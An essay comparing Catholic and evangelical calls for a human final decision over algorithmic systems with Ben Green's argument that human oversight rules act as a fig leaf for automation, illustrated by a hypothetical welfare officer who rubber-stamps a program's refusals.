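# Religious demands for a human final decision and the charge that they legitimize automation

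## What religious bodies mean by a human final decision

Under a rule requiring a human final decision, a person rather than a computer system must make or approve the decision that takes effect. Catholic authorities have asked for such rules in medicine, border control and war, and evangelical leaders in the United States have signed a statement that keeps moral responsibility with human beings whatever the technology does. Critics doubt that such rules protect anyone. They argue that an overworked person who trusts the software will sign whatever it produces, so the signature only makes automation look respectable and gives the institution someone to blame. Whether this criticism applies to the religious position depends on what churches ask of the person who signs, and they have asked for more than one thing.

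In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer works in a city welfare office where a program reads each application and marks some for refusal. No refusal takes effect until she approves it. On paper this is decision support, meaning that a system recommends and a person decides. She has eight hours to review 120 marked files, or four minutes each, but reading a file properly takes about twenty. In her first week she reads what she can, and the program seems right most of the time. By the second month she opens each file, sees the mark and approves the refusal without reading the application.

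Automation bias has set in, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough independent checking. Her approval is now a rubber stamp, an approval given without the time, knowledge or freedom to refuse. She could still enter an override, a decision that departs from the program's recommendation, but each one requires a written justification and fifteen minutes she does not have. So the office has slid into delegation, where the system's output takes effect as the decision, in form or in practice. Here it does so only in practice, since under the official procedure she still decides. If the office wrongly refuses someone and a newspaper finds out, her managers will point to her name on the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

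### Supervision and non-delegation

Religious bodies make two distinct demands. The first, supervision, requires a person to oversee the system and answer for the result. The second, non-delegation, forbids handing certain decisions to a system at all. Church documents often contain both, sometimes in adjacent sentences, so the two are easy to mistake for one.

The standard Catholic statement on human supervision of AI comes from the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a doctrinal note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments wrote and Pope Francis approved. *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, a report by the Catholic news agency CNS, quotes the note's central formula that "ultimate responsibility for decisions made using AI rests with the human decision-makers". The note adds that there must be accountability at each stage of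 the process.

Taken alone, the formula establishes who must answer for a decision, but not what that person must do before making it. The benefits officer has ultimate responsibility for her 120 files in the sense that her name is on them. The addition about stages extends responsibility to the people who bought the program, chose how readily it marks a claim for refusal, and set her caseload, since each of them acted at a stage. An office that took the addition seriously would have to consider them as well as her when it looked for the person at fault.

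*Antiqua et Nova* also explains why a person should make the final decision. As CNS reports, it says that only a human being is self-aware enough to listen to conscience, judge with prudence and look for the good that a given situation allows. This is a reason to require human judgment, and a signature is at best evidence that judgment took place. The document's passage on labour comes close to describing the officer's working day. It says that AI frequently forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines, and that it can deskill them and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks.

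Leo XIV, Francis's successor, set a stricter standard for human supervision in *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) published in May 2026. In paragraph 200 he requires that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". On a natural reading, control is effective only if the person can change the outcome, and self-aware only if she knows that she is making a decision and what she is deciding. A signature alone does not guarantee that either condition is met. But the paragraph concerns lethal force, so a welfare office could fairly reply that Leo was not writing about its work.

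Non-delegation appears two paragraphs earlier, in paragraph 198, where Leo holds that lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions may not be entrusted to artificial systems. He does not qualify this ban, so delegating such decisions carefully would still violate it. It is harder to tell which decisions count as irreversible. A killing plainly does, but the officer's files are less clear. The city can pay back a benefit that it wrongly refused, but an applicant may lose a flat in the months before the appeal, and back payment does not return the flat. Much of what public offices do with algorithms is similarly hard to classify.

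On medicine, the Vatican departments write in paragraph 74 that decisions about a patient's treatment, and the responsibility for them, must remain with the human person and "should never be delegated to AI". They object to handing over the decision, not to using software in hospitals, and two paragraphs earlier they welcome its help with diagnosis. In paragraph 75 they take a harder line and reject the use of AI to determine who receives treatment mainly by economic measures or metrics of efficiency. A doctor's approval would not answer that objection, because it concerns the standard the system uses to sort patients. The passage comes close to a domain ban, a rule that keeps a system out of a class of decisions whether or not a person signs off.

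People can come to delegate decisions without ever deciding to. At his general audience of 16 September 2026, covered in AFP's *Pope Warns About Growing Reliance On Algorithms* (2026), Leo spoke of the risk of becoming accustomed to leaving to algorithms decisions that belong solely to human conscience. This happened in the invented office, where the staff got used to letting the program refuse claims although nobody had decided that it should.

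### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo made the two demands together that autumn. On 30 October he received about twenty participants in a conference on the future of AI, according to *Leone XIV* (2026), a report on the Italian local news site Valledaostaglocal.it. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke in English and offered five considerations. He began by saying that the future of AI is not fixed and that people may steer its uses, change them and, where necessary, refuse them.

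In the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji. "Istnieje niebezpieczeństwo"*, Leo moves within two sentences from ruling out delegation to requiring oversight. He first said that people may never delegate certain decisions. He then warned that a person placed on a target list or entered in a border-control database may be reduced to a set of data. Directly afterwards, he said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under effective and responsible human oversight.

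News outlets word the supervision clause differently. Avvenire's *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026), a commentary in the Italian Catholic daily, refers to "informed" human *controllo*, which can mean control or checking. TVN24 uses a Polish phrase closer to "conscious supervision", and UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges against delegating decisions on weapons and borders to*, which relays the Italian agency ANSA in English, uses "informed" supervision. Most of these are translations of an English speech, so no argument should depend on a single word. Still, the wordings suggest different tests. The benefits officer is minimally informed when the file is open on her screen. She is conscious of what she is deciding only if she reads it, and she has control only if her refusal would be final.

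The demand is broader here than in paragraph 200 of the encyclical. It now covers decisions about freedom as well as life, and the border database extends it to ordinary administration, where officials detain people or turn them back without lethal force. Avvenire's commentator applies the idea to medicine, imagining algorithms that select intensive-care patients for the withdrawal of treatment or determine who enters palliative care. This extension is the commentator's own, but it is consistent with what the Vatican had already written about treatment decisions.

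AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that Leo also called for shared standards and independent oversight, which neither demand includes. Others could then examine and challenge decisions about the development and use of AI, with remedies for any harm. This would help the refused applicant more directly than anything the officer does, because it gives the applicant someone else to turn to. In the same speech, Valledaostaglocal.it reports, Leo gave a related warning against granting AI systems legal personality. He argued that this would weaken human responsibility and leave an injured person facing an entity with no face and no real capacity to answer.

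### When a person signs without judging

The two demands differ in practice only from the second month, when the benefits officer stops reading her files. Until then she meets both, because she oversees the program and answers for the result, and nobody has handed her decision to a machine.

If supervision means only that a named person answers for the outcome, the office complies, since it can produce her name and she could in principle have said no. If it means effective and informed control, the office fails, and the natural remedy is to keep the program and improve her working conditions, with fewer files, more training and an override that doesn't take fifteen minutes. Supervision in this sense also comes in degrees, so a city with a tight budget can improve it somewhat, report progress and keep using the program.

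An institution cannot partly satisfy non-delegation. The city has delegated, because the program's mark took effect as the decision and the click added nothing to it. The city must either find a way for someone to judge each case or stop using the program for refusals. If it cannot pay for enough officers, the refusals must wait until somebody has read the files. When an institution cannot secure real judgment, supervision requires it to make an effort, whereas non-delegation forbids it to go ahead.

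All this assumes that delegation in practice counts as delegation. A lawyer for the city might say that "delegate" and "entrust" refer to formal authority, that the city gave the program none, and that a person approves every refusal. On that reading, the officer's click satisfies the demand for non-delegation, which is then no stricter than the weakest form of supervision.

Leo's most concrete proposal has the same problem. He urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, UA.News reports. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a soldier approves each target on a screen, the weapon no longer fits that definition, even if he approves them at the officer's pace. Leo's own example of the target list therefore falls largely outside the ban he asked for. The person on the list has to rely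 on the supervision clause, and how much it protects him depends on how seriously an army takes its adjectives.

### Conditions from the English and Welsh bishops and from evangelicals

The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales has spelled out what supervision would require, though only for weapons. *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity* backs the Holy See's call for a binding treaty and sets three conditions for any weapon system. A human operator must manage the system to ensure that its use complies with international law and wider moral duties, which require an understanding of context that no algorithm can absorb. People must have such input at every stage of research, development and use. And the system must never be able to contradict what the operator has prescribed.

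When applied to the welfare office, the conditions cover some of what went wrong. The officer who clicks through brings no understanding of context to the file, so she fails the requirement on management. The requirement of human input at every stage would have involved someone with her experience when the city chose the program. The rule that a machine must not contradict its operator does not help the applicant, because the problem is the officer's failure to ever contradict the program. The rule guards against a machine that escapes its user's control, which this program has never done.

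None of the three conditions mentions time, although the bishops quote Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, who observed in 2013 that drone operators may lack the training or "adequate time to deliberate" over decisions that kill people thousands of kilometres away. The bishops draw from this a duty of pastoral care towards the operators. They treat the shortage of time as a burden on the person who decides, but leave it out of the test of whether a decision took place. A government could therefore meet all three conditions and provide pastoral care while giving the operator only forty seconds to decide.

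The bishops grant that autonomous weapons may strike more precisely, kill fewer civilians and take some of the fear and vengeance out of combat, and they do not claim that people make better decisions than machines. Following Tomasi, they argue that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, even though people apply both imperfectly. So a finding that the system makes fewer errors would not persuade them. They would need to hear that the operator had exercised some compassion or insight. They support a moratorium on the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons until a treaty guarantees human supervision, whereas the refusal in paragraph 198 of Leo's encyclical has no end date.

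Protestants have approached the question through moral responsibility. On 11 April 2019 the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI with nearly 70 signers (Strode 2019, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, Baptist Press). In its third article, quoted in Christianity Today (2019), the signers deny that people "can or should cede" their moral responsibility to any AI system. They add that God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they create.

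The word "can" makes the article's claim stronger than anything in the Catholic formulas, because it means that nobody is able to cede responsibility. If so, the officer remains responsible even after she stops reading, and so do the people who built the program, since God will judge them for what their tool does. But if people remain responsible however the work is arranged, an office has little reason to prefer one arrangement to another. The article contains no minimum of time or knowledge, and no decision that the signers close to software. In the same article, as Christianity Today quotes it, they affirm "the use of AI to inform and aid human reasoning and moral decision-making". That is decision support, and the officer's employer would describe her job the same way.

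## The charge that a required signature makes automation acceptable

If an employer can describe the officer's job in the evangelical signers' own words, he can also use those words when a reporter asks why a program is refusing people benefits. He can say that a trained official approves every refusal, as religious leaders and lawmakers have urged. Critics who call the rule a fig leaf say its main effect is to give him this answer. The strongest form of their argument has five steps.

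1. The people who review a system's output cannot do what the rule assumes, which is to catch the system's errors and weigh what it leaves out.
2. Citizens, judges and legislators find the rule reassuring all the same.
3. Because of that reassurance, institutions adopt systems that they could not otherwise defend.
4. When a system does harm, attention goes to the person who signed, and the people who built the system, bought it and set the caseload escape scrutiny.
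5. Anyone who calls for such a rule, and could have known that it works this way, shares responsibility for the harm.

The claims about reviewers, reassurance and adoption are empirical, and each could be false. The claim about scrutiny is partly moral. Disciplinary records can show who took the blame, but saying that managers "escape" implies that they deserved some of it. The last claim is entirely moral, and a critic needs it to argue that churches asking for a rule that works badly have done something wrong.

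### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, gives the fullest defence of the empirical claims. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend a role for people when governments use algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two kinds of American software that had already drawn protest: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home over neglect or abuse. He sorted the documents by their central principle about the human role.

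Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, on the model of European data protection law. Fourteen emphasize the official's discretion to depart from the recommendation. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, though between them they call for a reviewer who can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. He chose some of the documents because the tools were controversial, so the counts don't reliably show how common each approach is worldwide, but his argument depends only on all three approaches existing and each of them failing.

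Any nominal human involvement satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions, so the benefits office would comply in the second month as easily as in the first. In Green's reading of the research, letting people override an algorithm does little better, because they tend to override it in the wrong cases. Training meant to make human involvement meaningful reduces automation bias without removing it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green says the vast majority of studies support this conclusion, though he reports as an exception that staff in Allegheny County managed to override many of their tool's errors.

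These findings reflect a problem that more time would not solve. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and they then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is sound is harder than making one unaided. If he is right, giving the officer the twenty minutes a file needs, instead of four, would let her read the application, which matters a great deal to the applicant, but she might still be poor at telling the program's good refusals from its bad ones.

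In Green's account, the second flaw follows from the first. Oversight that doesn't work still eases people's doubts, which makes them more likely to accept algorithms that deserved more resistance. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, decided by the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016. The court had to decide whether sentencing judges could consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Despite concerns about errors, bias and due process, it allowed the score on condition that judges used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. The score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and the court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that may never change a sentence is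 useless.

*Loomis* is strong evidence for the step from reassurance to adoption, because judges who had stated their doubts about a tool gave human discretion as a reason for allowing it. Otherwise, Green relies largely on agencies' and vendors' written defences of their products. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its tool has few if any unintended adverse effects because workers are willing to use their own discretion. Such statements show that officials expect the argument to persuade people, but not that it persuaded the public or that the county would have dropped the tool without it. A city that is short of money might buy the welfare program regardless of what anyone thought of the signature.

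On scrutiny, Green points to the Austrian employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support a jobseeker gets. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics object, it calls it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. An institution that describes a system in both ways can take credit for its successes and blame staff for its failures. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green grants that the officers could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to give officers such an unreliable tool.

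### If the reviewers were good at it

Green thinks reviewers can improve. In some experiments, people wrote down a preliminary decision before they saw the algorithm's suggestion, and this can improve the result. If such methods worked so well that reviewers accepted every sound output and rejected every unsound one, the first step of the charge would be false, and one might expect the rest to fail too.

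Green argues that even perfect human review would not make every automated system acceptable. A perfect reviewer corrects mistakes, but some systems are objectionable even when they make none, such as facial recognition that lets the police follow people around a city. Competent review would make those systems harder to oppose, because the agency could point to a safeguard that worked. The Vatican departments' objection to rationing care by measures of efficiency also applies even when the system makes no mistakes.

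Unlike the complaint about exhausted clerks, which was that the signature gives false comfort about errors, this one is that the signature draws attention to errors when people should be asking whether the system ought to exist. To accept it, one must already believe that the system is unjust. The system's owners will dispute that, and no experiment on reviewers could settle the matter. The charge is therefore harder to refute than its empirical critics might hope, but it holds only against systems that are wrong on other grounds.

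### Making the institution answer first

Green argues that human oversight mostly fails, and he would move the burden of proof to the agency in a procedure he calls institutional oversight. He does not propose letting algorithms run alone, nor does he want governments to reject them altogether.

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing. Some uses would cross red lines, and no safeguard could make them acceptable. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on judgment about the individual case and how reliable the algorithm has proved in open and rigorous tests. People should decide alone when a case needs much judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. The algorithm can handle most or all of the decision when the case needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable.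 In cases between these two, people should keep deciding alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If the agency still wanted people and software to work together, it would have to show that they can. Green suggests experiments with lay people, then with the professionals who will use the system, then monitoring once it is running. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the system could be used. His model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments that want surveillance technology must report on it publicly and get the city council's approval.

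Under this procedure the welfare office would have had to prove, before it bought the program, that officers with 120 files a day could spot wrongful refusals. It would very likely have failed. Had the council approved the program anyway, its members' names would be on the decision along with hers, which is the procedure's main attraction for anyone worried about scapegoats. But a report and a vote can become formalities too, and a council's approval may reassure people more than a clerk's signature did. Green concedes that real public participation in such decisions is still an unsolved problem.

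A church could support most of this without changing its own position. Monsignor Paul Tighe writes in the foreword to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that civil society should have a say in regulating AI, rather than technology companies and politicians settling it by themselves. The book is by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, a group of North American scholars whom the Vatican invited to study AI. The disagreement would be over Green's willingness to let a reliable algorithm make some decisions with nobody signing, provided that they need little individual judgment. Paragraph 198 of *Magnifica humanitas* rules that out for any decision that cannot be undone, however reliable the algorithm.

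### From governments to churches

The documents Green examines come from legislatures, public agencies, courts, software vendors and foundations, and none comes from a religious body. Applying his criticism to churches is therefore an inference, and it has to account for how a church differs from a regulator.

An agency that complies with a regulator's rule can tell a court that it has done what the law requires. This protection is a large part of why a signature is valuable even when the signer reviews nothing. An encyclical has no legal force, so a hospital that fully follows papal teaching gains no permit and no defence against a lawsuit.

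But a church can offer moral approval, whereas regulators only decide what a hospital may legally do. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on the encyclical, stresses that Leo's letter has the full authority of Catholic social teaching, which sets it above *Antiqua et nova*. If a Catholic hospital's software appears to satisfy a papal formula, the board might stop asking whether using it is right, a question that legal compliance had left open. Church approval could well make people less watchful than a regulation would. This is a plausible conjecture about how believers and institutions respond, but Green's survey has no evidence on it.

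An institution could use at least one sentence of the encyclical in this way. In paragraph 103 Leo condemns selection by algorithm "without anyone bearing responsibility". If the phrase is read as a test, the welfare office can pass it by pointing to the officer's name on every refusal. A moral crumple zone could therefore satisfy the words of the paragraph while defeating the purpose that most readers would find in it. Leo may have meant the phrase to describe what is wrong with such systems rather than to state a condition for using them, but a director looking for a justification would have no reason to read it that way.

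Religious writers on AI have described a related problem, "ethicswashing". *Foundations, Frameworks and Faith(s)*, an essay Dan Heck wrote for AI and Faith, a group concerned with religion and AI ethics, recalls a period when corporations adopted ethical principles for show and never intended to follow them. Heck is criticizing insincere companies. The charge against required signatures is harder to answer because it also applies to sincere institutions. A company that breaks its stated principles can be exposed and shamed, but the welfare office follows its rule, and an auditor would find an approval on every file.

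Heck also describes a later phase of "ethicsbashing," in which prominent figures flaunted their contempt for AI ethics and claimed credit for honesty. The critics of ethicswashing had wanted companies to live up to their principles, but some of their audience concluded that principles were worthless. The fig-leaf charge runs the same risk. If religious leaders stopped asking for a human decision because institutions fake it, some institutions would stop pretending and automate openly. Heck argues that ethics works slowly, by laying a foundation for laws and then management practices, so a lack of early results is no reason to give up on it. This is a fair reply to impatient critics but a weaker one to Green, who argues that the rules do harm in the meantime.

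*Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the second book by the Vatican's invited scholars, the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, comes closer to Green's subject. It sorts tasks by how cautious people should be about automating them. Work that calls for judgment, empathy and practical wisdom should never be handed over completely, and for such work the only question is how humans should be "in the loop", not whether they should be. Green would first ask whether the algorithm should be in the loop. The difference matters because the city can start looking for the right human role after it has bought the program, when the decision Green cares about most has already been made.

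The scholars want more than a human presence. In medicine and criminal justice, where mistakes can be catastrophic, they want human judgment from the start, and they want people harmed by an AI system to have a right of appeal. Green is sceptical of appeals because a right to human review after the fact puts the work on the injured person, who may not know that the right exists. The harm may also be done before anyone responds, as when an applicant has already lost her flat.

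### Whether this is scandal

Catholic moral theology uses the word "scandal", which in everyday English means a public outrage, for conduct that makes it easier for someone else to do wrong. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition 1947), defines it as "something less rightly done or said, that occasions another's spiritual downfall", and by a downfall he means a sin. The word comes from the Greek for a stumbling block. Someone else's conduct can give a person an occasion to sin but can never be the full cause, because only the person's own will is enough to make him sin.

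For Aquinas, an act done "less rightly" may be evil in itself or may only look evil. He takes an example from Saint Paul, a man who eats in an idol's temple. The man does not intend to worship, so the act is not sinful in itself, but an onlooker may mistake the meal for worship and be led to worship the idol. Critics of the religious demand have something similar in mind. When a church praises human responsibility, it means that a person should exercise judgment, but a director sees only a

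 signature and sets up his office accordingly.

The parallel is imperfect, because scandal requires somebody to sin and it is not obvious who does. The refused applicant is the one wronged. The officer approves files she hasn't read, but her caseload leaves her little choice. The most likely sinner is a director who buys the program knowing that nobody will read the files. But Green's concern about false security also covers officials who honestly believe that oversight works. A director who believes this is mistaken, but the church has not led him into sin unless he ought to have checked. Applicants suffer the same harm in either case, so scandal covers only part of the critics' objection.

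What the church has done also matters. Aquinas speaks of active scandal when a person intends to lead another into sin, or does something that by its nature tends to lead him there. Passive scandal can occur without any fault in the person who occasions it, as when an ill-disposed onlooker uses a good deed as an excuse to sin. Nobody suggests that churches want officials to sign files unread. There is nothing wrong with a church demanding effective and self-aware control, and if a director responds with a rubber stamp, the fault is his. A church that asked only for a signature would be harder to defend, as would a bishop who publicly commended the welfare office without asking how many cases each officer handles.

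The case of Saint Peter falls between these. He kept away from gentile converts to avoid scandalizing the Jews, and scandalized the converts instead. Aquinas agrees with Augustine that Peter was to blame, for acting somewhat imprudently, but adds that the fault was too slight to give the converts sufficient ground for stumbling, and that they were guilty of their own fall. Loose wording in a church document might be a real but similarly slight fault, too small to excuse a director who relies on it to build a system of refusals.

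Aquinas also considers good acts that make people stumble. If they stumble through weakness or ignorance, one should hide or postpone the act until someone has explained the matter to them, provided that the delay brings no immediate danger. If they still stumble after the explanation, he attributes it to malice and holds that it would no longer be right to give up the good act on their account. He is stricter about teaching, and holds that a teacher should suit the truth to the time and the audience but may never suppress it and teach error to avoid scandal.

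On these principles, a church that learns how offices are using its words need not stop asking for human judgment, and it can hardly postpone the request while cities are buying the software. But it should explain to those offices what a signature must involve. It could sensibly begin with the phrase in paragraph 103, because a director can satisfy that phrase, read alone, by printing the officer's name at the bottom of the refusal letter.

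## The defence that a rubber stamp fails the religious demand

Defenders of the religious position reply that such a director has broken the rule he claims to follow, because the Church asked for a person to judge each case and the person he supplied clicks without judging. If they are right, Green's findings describe what happens when institutions fail to do what churches ask, and do not count against the request itself.

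This defence can sound like an evasion, because the defender of any failed rule can say that nobody has properly tried it. It carries weight only if the tradition had a definite idea of what a decision is before the criticism arose. Catholic moral theology had one centuries before computers existed.

### Human acts

Catholic theologians use "human act" for only some of the things people do. In the Holy See's *Article 4 The Morality Of Human Acts*, part of the Church's official summary of its teaching, human acts are those that a person freely chooses after a judgment of conscience, and only these can be good or evil. Talking in one's sleep, for example, is not a human act. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the full summary, defines conscience as a judgment of reason by which a person recognizes the moral quality of a concrete act she is about to perform, is performing or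 has already performed.

The word "concrete" matters for the benefits officer. By the second month she believes the program is usually right, but that is a general opinion about the program. She has formed no judgment about refusing this particular applicant, whose file she hasn't read.

A critic might object that an official who approves a claim without reading it has still judged something, because she chose to trust the program. Trusting a reliable instrument is often sensible, and doctors act on laboratory results without repeating the test. The objection is fair, so defenders go too far if they claim that an unread approval is no human act at all. She clicks deliberately, and one can ask whether her trust was reasonable. But the religious demand concerns judging the applicant's claim, and nobody in the office has done that.

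Catholics aren't the only ones who think a ruling involves more than a correct answer. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* (2025), an article in the journal Laws, describes how Rabbi Yehuda Shurpin answered a reader of the Jewish website Chabad.org who had asked whether AI could replace a rabbi. Shurpin wrote that accurate information is "merely one component" of interpreting Jewish law. He also thinks it matters whether the rabbi practises in the community and asks for divine help, so in his view even a program that never made a mistake would not be doing a rabbi's work.

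### Responsibility for an unread file

Catholic teaching holds people responsible for their acts only to the extent that the acts are voluntary. Paragraph 1735 of the Catechism lists factors that can reduce or remove "imputability", the degree to which an act counts against the person who did it. They include ignorance, inadvertence, duress, fear, habit, and other psychological or social factors. The officer could plead most of these. She doesn't know what the files contain, and late in the afternoon she approves some without noticing. She is afraid of falling behind, and after two months the clicking is a habit.

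None of this clears her completely. Under paragraph 1736 of the Holy See's Catechism, an act can be indirectly voluntary when it results from neglecting something the person should have known or done, as when a driver causes an accident because he never learned the traffic laws. Under paragraph 1791, ignorance is blameworthy when a person "takes little trouble to find out what is true and good", or when a habit of sin has gradually almost blinded the conscience. Habit can therefore excuse the officer or count against her. A confessor would probably ask about the weeks in between, when she noticed that she had stopped reading and could have told somebody.

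Her managers have a weaker excuse. Under paragraph 1737, a bad effect counts against a person only if he could foresee it and could have avoided it. Whoever set her caseload could have foreseen with simple arithmetic that she would not read the files, and he could have hired more officers or set the program to mark fewer claims. Deliberately avoiding the arithmetic does not lessen his responsibility. USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the American bishops' edition, states in its passage on grave sin that external pressures can lessen the voluntary character of an offence, but feigned ignorance increases it.

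Defenders can use this to make a better argument than simply claiming that nobody has tried the rule. An institution that presents the officer as the responsible human has to maintain that she acted knowingly and freely. Under Catholic teaching, the more it overworks and frightens her, the less responsible she is, and the less it can claim that a responsible person decided. The overwork and fear that excuse her are therefore also evidence against the institution. Excusing her doesn't make the refusal just, because an evil done in blameless ignorance remains an evil under paragraph 1793, and someone still has to put it right.

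The argument has a gap. These paragraphs of the Catechism are about guilt, which comes in degrees, and were never meant as rules for running an office. They settle the extreme case of an officer who reads nothing. But a reviewer who reads half of every file acts with some knowledge and some freedom, and the Catechism doesn't specify how much of either is enough.

### What Leo asks for beyond a name

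*Magnifica humanitas* fills part of the gap. A director could meet the concern in paragraph 103 about selection "without anyone bearing responsibility" by printing a name on the letter. Paragraph 105 makes it hard to believe that the name is enough, because Leo asks there for the power to justify, challenge and remedy decisions. The officer cannot justify a refusal when she doesn't know the grounds for it, and a name on a letter gives the applicant no way to get it reversed.

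Paragraph 199 requires time for moral judgment, which the English and Welsh bishops left out of their three conditions. It also requires an identifiable and verifiable chain of responsibility. "Verifiable" may be the most useful word of all to an inspector, because the officer's signature identifies her but doesn't verify what she did before signing. A record of whether she opened the application, with her reasons for refusing it, would let an outsider check. Paragraph 105 comes long before the passage on lethal force, so the city could not answer it by objecting again that Leo was writing about war.

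In paragraph 109 Leo refuses to confine communities to "mere oversight" of standards set elsewhere. A reviewer could not satisfy this demand even with unlimited time, because she would still be checking cases against a standard in which neither she nor the applicants had any say. *Religious Actors as Friction Creators Shaping the AI Dialogue* gives the example of Boston's public schools, which calculated start times by mathematical modelling without first consulting parents. A clerk who checked every timetable for errors would not have addressed the parents' complaint.

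Green worried that even a safeguard that works, such as competent review, can distract people from asking whether the system should exist. Paragraph 109 is also the best religious reply to this worry, because a community that helps set the standard can ask that question. But Leo's phrase does not give the community a veto, and a city could consult residents and then do what it had planned.

### A warning from a weapons operator

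The claim that a signature can hide a delegation doesn't depend on the theology of human acts. Emelia Probasco bases it on her experience in the US military, where she operated Tomahawk missiles and the Aegis missile-defence system. She now studies the military's use of AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published her remarks to an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders. ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* lists her on the assembly's panel on the moral challenges of AI and war. The assembly met on 14–16 July 2026 in the papal grounds at Castel Gandolfo, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

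Probasco denies that a human being in an AI decision system is "automatically a failsafe". Including one may provide accountability "in the thin sense" that everyone knows whom to blame, but she thinks nobody should take credit for that without first demanding that the person be prepared. Preparation means training, certification and regular exercises, engineers working alongside military units, and technical, political and military oversight proportionate to the gravity of the decision. In her view, a state that will not pay for all this "has already delegated the decision to the machine", whatever its written policy.

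This answers the city's lawyer, who argued that nobody had delegated anything to the program because it had no formal authority. Probasco judges delegation by what the institution has paid for. Her test is also easier to apply than one that requires knowing what the officer was thinking, since budgets and training records can be inspected.

She is friendlier to the technology than this might suggest. Leo warns that AI makes conflict more impersonal and reduces victims to data, and she replies that armies did both before they had AI. Tired and frightened people already make lethal choices with little information. She imagines officers planning with ten or more AI models, each producing scenarios that challenge their assumptions, because a single model that sounded objective could skew the discussion. She also distinguishes finding evidence from reaching a verdict. She would be greatly troubled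 by a program that simply gave a soldier a verdict on whether a strike met the legal tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction, but one that found the relevant evidence faster might leave him just as long to consider it. In the welfare office, a program that gathered an applicant's documents would help the officer, whereas the existing one gives her an answer before she has considered the question.

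She argues in her remarks that preparation is necessary, but she offers no data showing that well-prepared people catch a system's errors, and Green would want some. The theology doesn't help answer whether preparation is ever sufficient.

### Conditions for a real decision

One can work out what a real decision requires by asking what an office would have to provide to remove the factors that reduce responsibility. The office would have to give the reviewer enough time to prevent inadvertence. To prevent ignorance, she would need information about the case and the competence to understand it, which includes knowing the kinds of mistake the program makes. To remove duress and fear, the office would have to assure her that refusing will bring no penalty. She would also need the authority to refuse, because without it she could not avoid a bad effect and so, under paragraph 1737, would not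 be accountable for it.

Suppose the city responds to the criticism by shortening her list until she can read every file properly. She opens an application that the program has marked for refusal, reads all of it and finds nothing wrong. The screen gives no reason for the mark, so she can't tell whether she has missed something. She asks, and learns that the applicant's address doesn't match the one in another database. Nobody has taught her how often that database is out of date. She decides to grant the benefit anyway, but her override goes to a supervisor, who can restore the refusal and usually does. In December her manager asks why she overrides the program more often than her colleagues do, and by spring she has stopped overriding it.

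She had plenty of time throughout, so an inspector who checked only that would have passed the office. But she lacked first information, then competence, then authority, and in the end she suffered for disagreeing. Time is the easiest of the five conditions to measure, so a city under criticism will probably provide it first and may not provide the others.

A written right to override doesn't help much if she cannot tell when to use it. In his preface to *Reclaiming Human Agency* by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, Bishop Paul Tighe recalls a traditional distinction between "freedom from" constraint and "freedom for" the good, which requires the virtues needed to act well. By analogy, an office could remove every obstacle to overriding the program, but its staff could still have lost the skill of assessing claims because the program had been doing it for them.

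Even when all five conditions are met, an officer may fall into the habit of clicking through files without reading them, because the program has been right for months and reading is tedious. Probasco's regular exercises might help if the office included files with known errors, though she doesn't mention this use. The conditions are therefore a minimum that makes judgment possible but doesn't ensure it.

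### Someone to appeal to

A human decision can have value even when it doesn't catch an error. A refused applicant who knows which officer decided his case can ask her for reasons, tell her what the file left out and ask her to reconsider. The Catechism offers a basis for this in paragraph 1738, where the Holy See teaches that people owe each other recognition as free and responsible beings. An applicant who can argue with the officer receives some of that recognition even if she turns him down again.

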